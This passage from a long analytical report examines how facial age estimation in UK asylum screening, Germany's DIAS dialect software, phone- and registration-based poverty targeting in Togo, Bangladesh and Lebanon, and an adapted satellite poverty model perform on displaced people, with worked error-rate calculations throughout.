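NIST's regional results also leave out many people the UK will encounter. Its East African group covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, but not Eritrea, and none of its six regions includes Syria, Iraq or Iran. So the regional figures give no direct estimate for the girl with the Syrian mother.

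These results do not come from an unusually poor product. Cognitec (2025) announced in August that its earlier version had the best average rank in NIST's test across both sexes and all six regions. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest entries, which included Cognitec's. The company told Lighthouse Reports that the same kind of bias affects every algorithm in the test and that its own bias is low compared with software of similar accuracy. It blamed image quality for much of the problem and said it was diversifying its data, but it would not discuss the Home Office project.

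A purchaser could still choose a much worse product. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a NIST report updated in August 2025, found that the rate at which products estimated a 17-year-old to be 25 or older in office photographs ranged from 1.9% to 52%. The rate for Cognitec's earlier version was 2.7%.

Mean absolute error, which suppliers often quote, can hide such differences because it does not show how many errors are large overestimates. For people aged 18 to 24, the earlier Cognitec version had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years on office photographs and 3.1 years on border photographs. The gap is only 0.6 years, but even a small upward shift in estimated ages can put many 16- and 17-year-olds above a threshold of 18.

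### How the challenge age works

A shop that must not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 may set a higher limit, called a challenge age, and ask everyone who looks younger than 25 for proof of age. If software used the same challenge age for asylum seekers, it would classify a person as an adult only if it estimated their age at 25 or more. Anyone with a lower estimate would be treated as a child.

The next table uses invented figures to show what happens as the limit rises. Estimates for 16-year-olds follow a bell curve centred on 16.2 years in group A and 18.2 in group B, because the software judges those in group B to be two years older. The last column covers 22-year-olds whose estimates centre on their true age. The standard deviation is 2.5 years for all three groups.

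| Challenge age | Children in group A called adults, per 10,000 | Children in group B called adults, per 10,000 | Ratio of B to A | 22-year-olds treated as children, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2,358 | 5,319 | 2.3 | 548 |
| 21 | 274 | 1,314 | 4.8 | 3,446 |
| 24 | 9 | 102 | 11 | 7,881 |

Raising the limit from 18 to 24 protects nearly all the children in both groups, but it protects group A more effectively, so the ratio between the groups rises from 2.3 to 11. This happens because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from its centre, and 24 is further from group A's centre than from group B's.

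Lighthouse Reports found that with an age threshold of 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old as an adult if the teenager was West African rather than Eastern European. With a threshold of 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

The widening ratio is a poor reason to keep the limit at 18. In the table, far fewer of group B's children are wrongly classified at 24, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 2,961 children per 10,000 to 93. The ratio does matter for deciding whom to check after launch. If the groups are the same size, group B has 69% of the wrongly classified children at a limit of 18 and 92% at a limit of 24, so an audit that recruited mostly from group A would find almost no errors.

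The table's last column shows the main drawback of the higher limit. Hanaoka and colleagues give real figures for the earlier version of Cognitec's software on good office photographs, averaged over both sexes and six regions.

| True age | Estimated at 25 or over | Estimated at 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

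With a limit of 25, the software would wrongly classify 2.7% of 17-year-olds as adults and fail to identify 87.5% of 20-year-olds as adults. With a limit of 28, it would miss almost 97% of 20-year-olds. A high limit therefore makes the software fairly safe for children but of little use for identifying adults aged 18 to 20, who are the hardest for officers to judge. It could still identify a 35-year-old who claims to be 17, but an officer could probably do that without software.

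Even these low rates differ widely between groups. At a limit of 25, the earlier version classified 8% of 17-year-old East African girls as adults, compared with 0.6% of East African boys and 0.6% of Eastern European girls. The rate for West African boys was 4%. The samples were small, so the higher figures have margins of error of two or three percentage points, but a single rate for "Africans" would clearly have been misleading. Error rates are also higher for lower-quality photographs.

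The mix of ages in a test can also make a product look more accurate than it is. The 17-year-olds in the table were nine times as likely as the 14-year-olds to be taken for 25 or over. A supplier could report a low error rate for "children aged 14 to 17" because its test included many 14-year-olds, while most unaccompanied children who claim asylum in the UK are 16 or 17. A buyer should ask for a separate error rate for each year of age.

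The Home Office's guide describes the challenge age and says the software can allow a margin similar to the one officers use, but it does not specify how large that margin will be at the border. The finding that the software classified two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults was calculated without a margin, so it may overstate the errors under the eventual rules. But a margin protects a child only if it is applied before officers see the result. If the screen shows only "estimated age: 20", an officer may conclude that a 16-year-old is lying.

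### The case for using it anyway

UK immigration officers already decide, often within hours of a small boat's arrival, whether to treat someone as a child. Current rules allow them to treat a person who claims to be a child as an adult without further inquiry only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. If officers doubt the claim but the evidence doesn't meet that standard, they treat the person as a child and the local authority investigates further.

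The Home Office says the estimate will inform this decision but not replace it. In its reply to Lighthouse Reports, it said that when age is uncertain it will always treat people as children until a further assessment. The reply also said that it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the testing and trial reports independently. According to the guide, even the best systems have an error margin of about 2.5 years around ages 16 to 18, and accuracy varies with sex, place of birth and photograph quality.

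Cost was a large part of the choice. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the border security minister, said in UK Parliament's *Age assessment checks* (2025) that facial age estimation could give results much faster than bone X-rays or MRI scans, at a fraction of the cost and without a medical procedure. The contract is worth £322,000 over three years, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*.

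The errors officers make without software are the strongest argument for trying something new. As Jha recounts, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration examined 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and 22 of them turned out to be children. People whose cases reach a local authority are probably more likely than others to have been misjudged, so the error rate across all adult decisions is probably lower. More recent Home Office statistics, cited by the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, show that at least 326 people whom officers first assessed as adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children.

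Errors in the other direction can place an adult in a school or a children's home. According to the guide, some children claim to be adults so that they can stay with friends. An estimate of 15 might prompt an officer to question such a claim.

Whether the software would reduce these errors depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the officers'. Suppose officers wrongly take 10% of disputed children for adults and the software does so for 5%. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.5% of the children, and the software will often give officers a reason to reconsider. If the software fails only on children whom the officers also misjudge, both will be wrong about 5%. The true figure is probably higher than 0.5%, because officers and software both rely largely on the face. The Home Office does not appear to have published the comparison needed to settle this, between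 officers' decisions with and without the software's estimate.

A rule that the estimate can count only in favour of treating someone as a child could also limit the harm, because an overestimate would then leave a child no worse off than under the current system. But more adults would pass as children. The guide contains no such rule, and ministers have promoted the software mainly as a way to catch adults who pose as children.

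### Objections and the position in late 2026

Jha argues that the timing of the decision is a problem regardless of its accuracy. Officers decide before anyone has considered the asylum claim, and usually before the young person has seen a lawyer. Their decision determines whether the person enters the system for children or for adults. Someone treated as an adult may have to live with adults, may be detained, and loses the right to have a responsible adult at their interview. They cannot appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. The UK Supreme Court upheld the underlying policy in 2021, reasoning that people should challenge individual mistakes rather than the policy as a whole. Bringing such a challenge is a heavy burden for a child who has just arrived alone. Jha adds that calling the tool "assistive" puts it outside most of the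 rules meant for high-risk AI.

Critics disagree about whether the government should use the software. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepts that it could help with initial decisions, provided it remains advisory and is independently validated first. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. Anna Bacciarelli, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told reporters that a promise of human judgement offers little reassurance because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own.

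The government also disbanded its scientific committee on age estimation days before announcing the plan. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, two former members said that nobody had consulted them and that they had grave doubts about the technology. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspects that ministers closed the committee because it would have been "quite damning", but Eagle's statement thanked the committee and promised to keep consulting experts. Cole's scientific objection is more useful. He says the government argued that the members' expertise in growth and ageing was not relevant to this software, even though the facial changes it analyses are biological.

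Eagle had hoped to integrate the software fully into age assessments during 2026, subject to testing. The May 2026 guide set a later timetable, with testing throughout 2026 and use at the border planned for 2027. Jha described the same timetable on 2 November 2026. The guide states that the software is not yet used for real decisions, although Biometric Update described the contract as a move into "operational use". According to the campaign group Foxglove's page *Email Shabana Mahmood*, updated in late October, the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

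### Germany's dialect software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses a program called DIAS to help check where asylum seekers come from. The applicant speaks into a telephone for about two minutes, describing a picture in their first language. The program compares the recording with its language models, calculates a probability for each dialect and produces a report for the applicant's file. A caseworker can then ask more specific questions at the interview, for example about the region the applicant says they left.

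BAMF began using DIAS in September 2017, mainly for Arabic, and had produced about 1,200 usable analyses by that October, according to an early German parliamentary paper. It added Dari, Persian and Pashto in July 2022. These four languages do not cover people who speak only Tigrinya or Somali.

The reported accuracy is hard to interpret. In reply to a freedom of information request, BAMF (2022) gave a recognition rate of about 85% for the Arabic models. This overall rate does not show how well the program recognises each Arabic dialect, and it does not apply to Dari, Persian or Pashto. The requester also asked for an evaluation whose results BAMF had expected in the second quarter of 2018, and BAMF answered that an evaluation was "still planned".

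Even a uniform accuracy rate of 85% would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people say they come from a place where everyone speaks one Arabic dialect, and 900 are telling the truth. If the program recognises the dialect of 85% of the truthful people, it will assign a different dialect to the other 135. Even if it also flags all 100 people who are lying, 135 of the 235 people flagged, or 57%, will have told the truth.

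A correctly identified dialect can also mislead about nationality, because dialects cross borders and people pick up the speech of those around them. A child of Syrian refugees who grew up in Egypt may sound Egyptian. A stateless Palestinian from Damascus may sound like their Syrian neighbours, which would support their account of where they lived but could not establish a nationality.

The German government accepts much of this. In answer to a parliamentary question, it said on 20 November 2026 that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account and do not bind caseworkers (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, 2026). The opposition members who asked the question say that in practice the results often strongly influence decisions. A legal analysis on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2026)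 also disputes the program's reputation as neutral and objective.

BAMF's staff guide to DIAS, *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022), covers how to repeat recordings of insufficient quality. BAMF can also send recordings to outside language experts, who can consider things a dialect score leaves out, such as a childhood spent in several countries.

Dialect software should be easier to test than age software, because losing a passport does not change how a person speaks, whereas hunger and a dangerous journey can change their face. BAMF could recruit people with reliable evidence of where they grew up, including some who had lived in several countries, and publish the error rate for each dialect. These rates would be far more informative than one figure for all of Arabic, although the test would leave out people whose communities have no documented members.

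Use of DIAS has fallen steeply since 2023.

| Year | Uses of DIAS | First asylum applications | Uses per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

Part of the change is that in April 2023 BAMF stopped running the program on people who give Pashto as their first language, although the Pashto model remains active. The government said skipping the test would speed up the large number of Afghan cases, even though the tool was meant to make caseworkers' jobs easier. This probably explains little of the overall fall, since Afghans made up 23% of uses in 2023 and still 19% in 2024. Their share has since risen to 34%, and most of them presumably speak Dari.

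Use also differs widely between offices. Trier's share of all uses fell from 7.3% in 2023 to 0.12% in 2024, while Heidelberg's rose from 8.3% to 30.8%. In 2025, four of BAMF's several dozen offices accounted for more than two thirds of all uses, so an applicant's chance of being tested probably depended heavily on which office handled the case.

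## Deciding who receives aid from phone and registration data

Aid agencies rarely have enough money for everyone who needs help, so they have to choose who receives it. Tax and payroll records are of little use where most people work informally or grow their own food. Agencies have traditionally sent interviewers to every household, asked village meetings to name the poorest families, or paid everyone in a poor district. Some now use models that estimate poverty from phone records or from the details refugees gave when they registered.

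### How a model ranks people by poverty

The method usually has four steps:

1. Interviewers survey a sample of households and measure how poor each one is, for example by adding up what it spends.
2. Developers match these households to data that already exist for many more people, such as phone records.
3. A model learns which patterns in the data go with poverty.
4. The model scores everyone else in the data. The agency pays the people with the poorest scores until the money runs out, or everyone below a set line.

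Phone companies record who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast. The World Bank explains that these records leave out the content of calls and texts, but that richer and poorer people often use their phones differently. Those differences can help estimate who is poor. A proxy means test makes a similar estimate from facts such as the number of rooms in a home, but someone normally has to collect those facts from every household.

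Two rates describe the mistakes:

exclusion error rate = people who qualify but are not selected / all people who qualify

inclusion error rate = people selected who do not qualify / all people selected

Suppose 290 of 1,000 people qualify for aid and a programme selects 290 people, 136 of whom qualify. It misses 154 of the 290 who qualify, an exclusion error rate of 53%. The inclusion error rate is also 53%, because each missed person's place goes to someone who does not qualify. The programme still does better than a lottery, which would miss an average of 71% of those who qualify.

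### Togo's cash programme

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people affected by the pandemic lockdown. People applied and received the money through a basic mobile phone. The government had no register of household incomes, so it first paid people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or taxi driver.

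Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method developed for this. It first used a wealth map made from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those areas and trained a model on hundreds of measures of phone use, including night-time calls and mobile payments. The available money could cover the poorest 29% of the people who registered.

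The researchers simulated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss, both in the rural programme and in an imaginary national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
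| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | Not measured | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model made fewer errors than both geographic methods. The study reports relative reductions of 4% to 21%, which amount to between two and 14 percentage points. The largest reduction was from 67% to 53%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such models, describes the phone method as substantially better than geographic targeting, which is fair for the rural programme but too strong for a national one.

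If Togo had had a full social registry, with up-to-date facts about every household, a means test would have missed 37% of the poorest people nationwide. Togo had no such registry and no time to build one during a pandemic. The 37% is a best case because the researchers fitted and tested the means test on the same survey, and tests used in practice go out of date.

The rural figures come from a phone survey that was too short to measure spending, so the researchers used a formula based on 12 facts about each household to define who was "truly poor." The formula explained about 48% of the variation in spending nationally, so some of the phone model's apparent errors may have come from the formula. About three quarters of those surveyed fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so many of the people counted as wrongly selected were poor by that standard.

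Much of the model's information was about location. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the poverty measure, and a version that used only call locations reached 0.35. Relying on location may work well in rural Togo, where people move little, but a family that has just fled a prosperous city could look well off because most of its recent calls came from there.

### Who dropped out before the score mattered

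The 53% figure covers only people with phones. To receive money, a person also had to have a voter ID, hear about the programme, register successfully, and have used the same SIM card in the preceding months. The next table multiplies the shares of people who met each requirement, using figures from Aiken and colleagues. The second row is phone ownership in rural areas. The last row is a worst case, based on the 27% of registered SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts in the preceding months. In the best case, 97% would have had a score.

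| Requirement | Share who met it | Left from 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Voter ID | 87% | 870 |
| Own phone | 50% | 435 |
| Tried to register | 40% | 174 |
| Succeeded in registering | 72% | 125 |
| SIM used recently enough to have a score | 73% | 91 |

By this calculation, 909 of 1,000 adults drop out before the model's score can help them. This is an overestimate because the requirements overlap. The 40% who tried to register is a share of all registered voters, including those without phones, so the table excludes people without phones twice. Without the phone row, 183 people remain instead of 91, or 243 with the best case for the last row. Even then, about three in four adults drop out.

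Some of them were not poor enough to qualify, and people who tried to register were poorer on average than those who did not. But suppose that only 183 of 1,000 poor adults received a score. The model correctly selected 61% of poor people who had a voter ID and managed to register, so about 112 of the 183 would be paid. A perfect model would raise that to 183. If all 1,000 had reached the existing model and it had selected 47% of them, the same share as among phone users generally, 470 would have been paid, if there was enough money. Radio advertisements and help with registration, which took an average of four attempts, could therefore have done more for poor people than a better algorithm.

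Requiring voter registration usually excludes refugees and stateless people, since countries generally reserve the right to register for citizens. Requiring a phone history is a particular problem for people who have just crossed a border, because they often buy a local SIM card on arrival, and a new card has no history to score.

### SIM cards and displaced women

Many countries require people to show identity papers to register a SIM card. *Digital inclusion for refugee women must go beyond connectivity* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that such strict document rules disproportionately affect displaced women. A woman without papers can borrow a phone, but then the records mix her calls with someone else's. If she uses a SIM card that a relative registered, an agency that matches phone numbers to names may take her for the relative. If she has no access to a phone, the model has no phone data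 to score.

An audit of the model's errors can easily miss the exclusion of people without phones. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that the phone method was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested it on heads of household with phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are equally poor, own phones at those rates, and all apply if they can. If the model finds 47% of the poor phone owners of each sex, it selects 155 women and 334 men. The model's error rate is the same for both sexes, but women receive only 32% of the payments. In practice, phone sharing would narrow the gap, because Novissi let several people register through one phone if each had their own SIM card and voter ID.

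### A direct comparison in Cox's Bazar

In 2023, GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in the part of Bangladesh that hosts most Rohingya refugees. The programme served communities around the camps, so it is only indirect evidence about the camps themselves. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) draws on the programme to compare phone data with the two methods that agencies most often use instead. The researchers measured the spending of about 5,000 households and checked how well each method identified the poorest 21%.

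| Method | Exclusion error | Rank correlation with spending |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 0.65 |
| Phone model | 68% | 0.23 |
| Community meeting | 74% | 0.15 |
| Poorest areas | 76% | 0.09 |
| Lottery | 79% | 0.00 |

The phone model did better than the community meetings but much worse than the means test. People at the meetings may have had a different idea of poverty, since they were more likely to choose widows and widowers than other households with the same spending. Counting those choices as errors assumes that spending is the right measure of need.

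Households without phones were a minor problem here because they made up only 4% of the sample and were no poorer than the rest. In rural Togo, 23% of households had no phone. An agency has to check how many households lack phones, and whether they are poorer, in each place where it works.

The main argument for phone data is cost. If a means test costs $5 per household and phone scoring costs almost nothing, a programme screening 100,000 households would save nearly $500,000 by using phone data. But in Cox's Bazar, 32% of the households the phone model selected were among the poorest, compared with 52% of those the means test selected.

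| Total budget | Reaches the poorest with a means test | Reaches the poorest with phone data |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $260,000 | $320,000 |
| $5 million | $2,340,000 | $1,600,000 |

With the smaller budget, the means test's interviews use up half the money, so phone data gets more to the poorest despite being less accurate. At these invented costs, the means test becomes the better choice when the budget is above $1.3 million. Using real budgets, Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

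### Where phone data is weakest

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tests in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual household possessions ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan, where the sample covered rural households in one province, to 0.59 in Togo, where it covered the whole country. In both countries with national samples, the models did worse when restricted to only rural or only urban people, since it is easier to tell a city trader from a subsistence farmer than to rank a group of farmers.

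This is discouraging for refugee camps, where most families have lost their possessions and live in similar conditions. Other methods also become less accurate when people are alike. Choosing by area may lose the most accuracy, so a phone model could still be the better option, though both would be poor.

Phone data was even worse at predicting short-term need. Its correlation with food security was between 0.04 and 0.17, and a correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation. An agency would therefore learn almost nothing from such a model about who is going hungry this month.

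An earlier study in Afghanistan had more favourable results. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records identified ultra-poor households nearly as accurately as survey measures of spending or wealth, and that combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. Adding phone data is therefore attractive where an agency already has survey answers, although collecting those answers removes much of the cost advantage of phone data.

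### The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon

In Lebanon, UNHCR and the World Food Programme could use registration data instead of phone records. Since 2016 they had used it to predict how much each Syrian refugee family spent. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version of this method, which guided more than $380 million a year in cash and other aid. Three of the seven researchers worked for UNHCR.

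The training data came from a survey of 4,364 refugee households. The researchers matched each household's spending to its registration details, including ages, schooling, disabilities, former occupations and district of residence. They then built a formula to predict spending from these details using lasso, a statistical method that gives each detail a weight and sets the weights of the least useful ones to zero. The agencies could apply the formula to every family in UNHCR's database. A family was classified as severely vulnerable if its predicted spending was below $87 per person per month.

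| Source of the household details | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing registration records | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| A short survey of every household | 24.3% | 28.6% |

The survey would have been only slightly more accurate than the registration records, and the difference was not statistically significant. Altındağ and colleagues estimate that visiting 200,000 households at $25 each would have cost $5 million. That would pay for a year of cash aid for more than 2,300 families, about as many as the survey would have kept from being wrongly excluded. Adding one question to the registration records, about whether a family lives in a tent, an apartment or other housing, would have closed most or all of the gap in accuracy.

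Lebanon's formula had a lower exclusion error than Togo's phone model (26.7% against 53%), partly because Lebanon's program covered a larger share of people. The formula selected about 55% of families, so a lottery would have missed 45% of those who qualified. Togo had money for only 29%, so a lottery there would have missed about 70%. Compared with a lottery, the formula cut the error by about two fifths and the phone model by about a quarter, so the formula still did better, but by a smaller margin than the raw error rates show.

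The researchers also tested the formula on 521 other households, whom interviewers visited without knowing its predictions. Its error rates were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than expected for those districts. This is good evidence that the formula worked on families whose data had not been used to build it. But the interviews were only two or three months after the original survey, so the test shows little about how well the formula would work years later.

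Neither survey could find refugees who were missing from the database, because both drew their samples from it. Lebanon had about 976,000 registered Syrian refugees in July 2018, while the study puts the total number of refugees in the country at more than 1.5 million. If the database covered 65% of refugees, and those outside it were equally poor, the formula would have reached

0.65 × 0.733 = 0.48

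or 48% of the refugees who qualified, an exclusion error of 52%. The true figure may be lower, since UNHCR may have known of some people it had not formally registered.

### Why families could not tell what had changed

Refugees in Lebanon have complained that their aid stopped without explanation. The formula makes an explanation hard to give. The agencies updated the formula and the scores every year, so a family could lose its aid because the weights had changed, even if its circumstances stayed the same.

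A son's eighteenth birthday could also push a family above the cutoff for aid, whether or not he found work. Men aged 18 to 50 made up 10% of the average household among those with the lowest predicted spending, but 46% among those with the highest. To be helpful, a caseworker would need to tell the family that the birthday had raised its score, not just that the score had risen, and let the family show that the son was unemployed or ill.

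Outsiders could not reconstruct the score either, because the researchers withheld some sensitive registration questions. An agency should not publish a family's medical information, for example, but it could still tell the family which of their details had raised or lowered their score.

Cash aid raises a family's spending, so a simple formula might have penalised people for having received it. The agencies avoided this by setting the weight on current aid to zero when calculating scores for the next round.

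### How quickly the models go out of date

Means tests steadily lose accuracy if they aren't updated. Using surveys from four African countries over ten years, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, found that exclusion and inclusion errors rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. Errors started at 42.4%, so they would reach about 51% after five years. Changes in households caused about three times as much of the loss of accuracy as changes in how household details relate to poverty. Retraining the model on a new sample would therefore fix only a small part of the problem if the register still held everyone's old details. The study recommends updating both the model and the register every one to three years.

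Phone models also become less accurate as they and their data age. In Togo, using a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old or more lowered the share of the poorest people who were identified by 5 to 7 percentage points. This would have cancelled most of the phone model's eight-point advantage over choosing the poorest prefectures. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so they could not have received an old score.

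In *Time Is (Not) Money*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti for about two years. The correlation between the users' wealth and the predictions of a model based on phone records fell from 0.438 to 0.366. But a new model trained on the later data did no better, at 0.318, so the old model's age may not have been the main cause of the decline. The researchers suggest that the pandemic and the move to internet messaging, which hides the pattern of calls and texts from phone companies, changed what phone records could reveal. Wealthier and better-educated people were also more likely to remain in the study, so the study provides weak evidence about the poorest users.

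The newest comparison, the 2026 study of four countries, had only one survey from each and could not measure ageing.

A sudden crisis can cause a larger error than several ordinary years. World Bank researchers found that models built on household surveys fail after a shock because housing, possessions and education barely change when people's welfare collapses. More sophisticated algorithms did not help, since the inputs lacked information about the change. Lebanon's formula had the same weakness, because refugees' schooling and former occupations stayed the same when the currency began to collapse in 2019. A new survey could show that families had become poorer on average, but the registration details would reveal little about which families had lost the most.

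### Using phone data to find where people have gone

Agencies can also use phone records without scoring individuals. Disha, a UN initiative that works with companies including Google, analyses anonymised phone data to see where people flee during disasters, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). The results help agencies decide where to send aid, and staff on the ground can then decide who receives it. People without phones are still missing from the data, but they can benefit if they fled to the same places as people with phones.

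Using phone data to decide who receives aid still depends on phone companies continuing to supply it. Flowminder, an organisation that estimates population movements, stopped receiving data from the operator Digicel in Haiti in June 2025. Flowminder's *Haiti, we're back!* reports that monthly estimates have resumed, with data up to February 2026, but that data for June to October 2025 is still missing. An agency using the same data to score applicants for cash aid would have needed another way to choose recipients during those five months.

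## Adapting a model with data from displaced people

Developers can sometimes adapt a model that does badly on displaced people instead of replacing it. They can train it further on a smaller set of data from those people (fine-tuning), or retrain it regularly as new results come in. Two studies from 2026 tried these approaches. One adapted a model that estimates living standards from satellite data, and the other was a randomised trial of software that recommends where in Switzerland refugees should live.

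### A satellite model trained on settled households

UNHCR's main household survey of displaced people is meant to run every two to five years in each country, while Landsat satellites photograph the same places every 16 days. Ndung'u and colleagues, from UNHCR, Chalmers University and the World Bank, used satellite images to estimate living standards in parts of South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia where displaced people live.

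The researchers started from an existing model trained on 140 national surveys, which covered about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries between 1990 and 2020. The model uses a series of satellite images of a square 6.72 km wide, along with night-time light levels, to estimate how well off the people there are. Reusing a trained model for a related task is called transfer learning. According to *Poverty Mapping*, it suits this field because satellite images are plentiful and reliable local poverty data are scarce.

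The data on displaced people came from surveys of about 17,900 households, including refugees, internally displaced people, returnees and their neighbours in host communities. The researchers scored each household from 0 to 100 based on its possessions, housing, services, food and land. They averaged the scores within each square and dropped squares with fewer than five households.

Their main measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the model explains:

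R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here *yᵢ* is the surveyed score in square *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the model's estimate and *ȳ* is the average surveyed score. Suppose three squares score 10, 20 and 30. Estimates of 12, 20 and 28 give an R² of 0.96. A model that estimates 20 for every square gets 0, because it explains none of the differences between squares. A model that estimates 35 for every square gets −3.4, so R² can be far below zero when a model's estimates are too high or too low on average.

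Without adaptation, the satellite model had an R² of 0.08 in South Sudan, 0.05 in Cameroon and −0.49 in Zambia. Its estimates bunched near the average of the national surveys it was trained on, so it hardly distinguished poorer areas from better-off ones. This bunching is a useful warning sign because an operator could notice it without knowing any true scores.

Shifting and stretching the estimates would not have fixed this, so the model needed to learn something new about these places. The estimates had correlations of 0.33, 0.41 and 0.21 with the surveyed scores. Rescaling them this way can raise R² to at most the square of the correlation, which here is 0.11, 0.17 and 0.04.

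### How the fine-tuning worked

The surveys produced only 608 usable squares: 211 in South Sudan, 238 in Cameroon and 159 in Zambia. A large neural network could memorise so few examples without learning anything that applies elsewhere. The researchers therefore froze the network's early layers, which respond to general visual patterns, and retrained only the later ones. They chose the number of frozen layers during model selection.

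They also made extra training images by shifting the frame slightly around densely surveyed places, which increased the total to 1,123. The shifted images overlap heavily, so they add much less information than 515 new squares would.

The model also received data on the presence, height and density of buildings, which the original had not used, so some of the improvement may come from the new data rather than the retraining. Ndung'u and colleagues also do not report a comparison with a simpler model trained only on the displacement surveys. The results can show that the original model needed adapting, but they are weaker evidence that its training on 1.2 million settled households helped. A regression on night-time lights and building density, tested on the same squares, would be an easy way to check.

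### Testing on unseen regions

Neighbouring squares tend to look alike and have similar living standards. If the researchers had picked test squares at random, many would have been next to training squares, and the model could have done well by recognising the neighbourhood. Its score would then have been weak evidence of how well it works in a settlement 200 km away.

The researchers divided each country into four regions and kept each region whole when they split the data. In one round, for example, they trained the model on two regions from each country, used a third to choose between versions of the model, and tested the chosen version on the fourth. They kept all shifted copies of a square in the same group.

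This is a much harder test than a random split, but it does not show how well the model would work in a fourth country, such as Chad, because all three countries contributed training data in every round. Survey dates were also mixed at random across the groups, so the researchers did not test the model on a later year.

### Results after adaptation

The study gives two sets of adapted results for each country, one in the main text and one in the appendix. They have the same caption but different numbers.

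| Country | R² without adaptation | R² after adaptation, main text | R² after adaptation, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Ndung'u and colleagues attribute South Sudan's strong result partly to its larger sample, but in the appendix South Sudan has the weakest result of the three. They do not explain the discrepancy.

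The two tables probably describe different test squares. Dividing the average squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the surveyed scores. For South Sudan, that variance is about 43 in the main text, 75 in the appendix and 230 in the test of the unadapted model. The same squares could not produce all three figures. Perhaps the tables come from different rounds of the regional test.

The size of the improvement in each country is therefore only approximate, but the mean absolute error fell in all three whichever table is right. In South Sudan it fell from 11.4 points to either 3.6 or 6.0, in Cameroon from 7.0 to 5.5 or 5.2, and in Zambia from 8.1 to 4.5 or 5.4. Adaptation very probably helped, but it is unclear from these results which country the model suits best.

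The study's most prominent result is an R² of 0.66 in squares that touch a camp, compared with 0.41 elsewhere. The mean absolute error was 4.37 points in the camp squares and 5.41 elsewhere. The study reports an error of 5.49 for all squares together. An average of the two groups could not be higher than both, so the overall and group figures must also come from different samples.

The researchers suggest that the model does better near camps because their layout, density and surrounding vegetation are visible from above. The number of households surveyed may also explain part of the gap. Some squares around camps contain more than 50 surveyed households, while many others have only a few. If household scores within a square have a standard deviation of 9, which is close to the figure for Zambia's Meheba settlement, the standard error is about 1.3 points for an average of 50 households and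 about 4 points for an average of five. Even a perfect model would appear to make sizeable errors in squares with so few households.

### What the estimates can be used for

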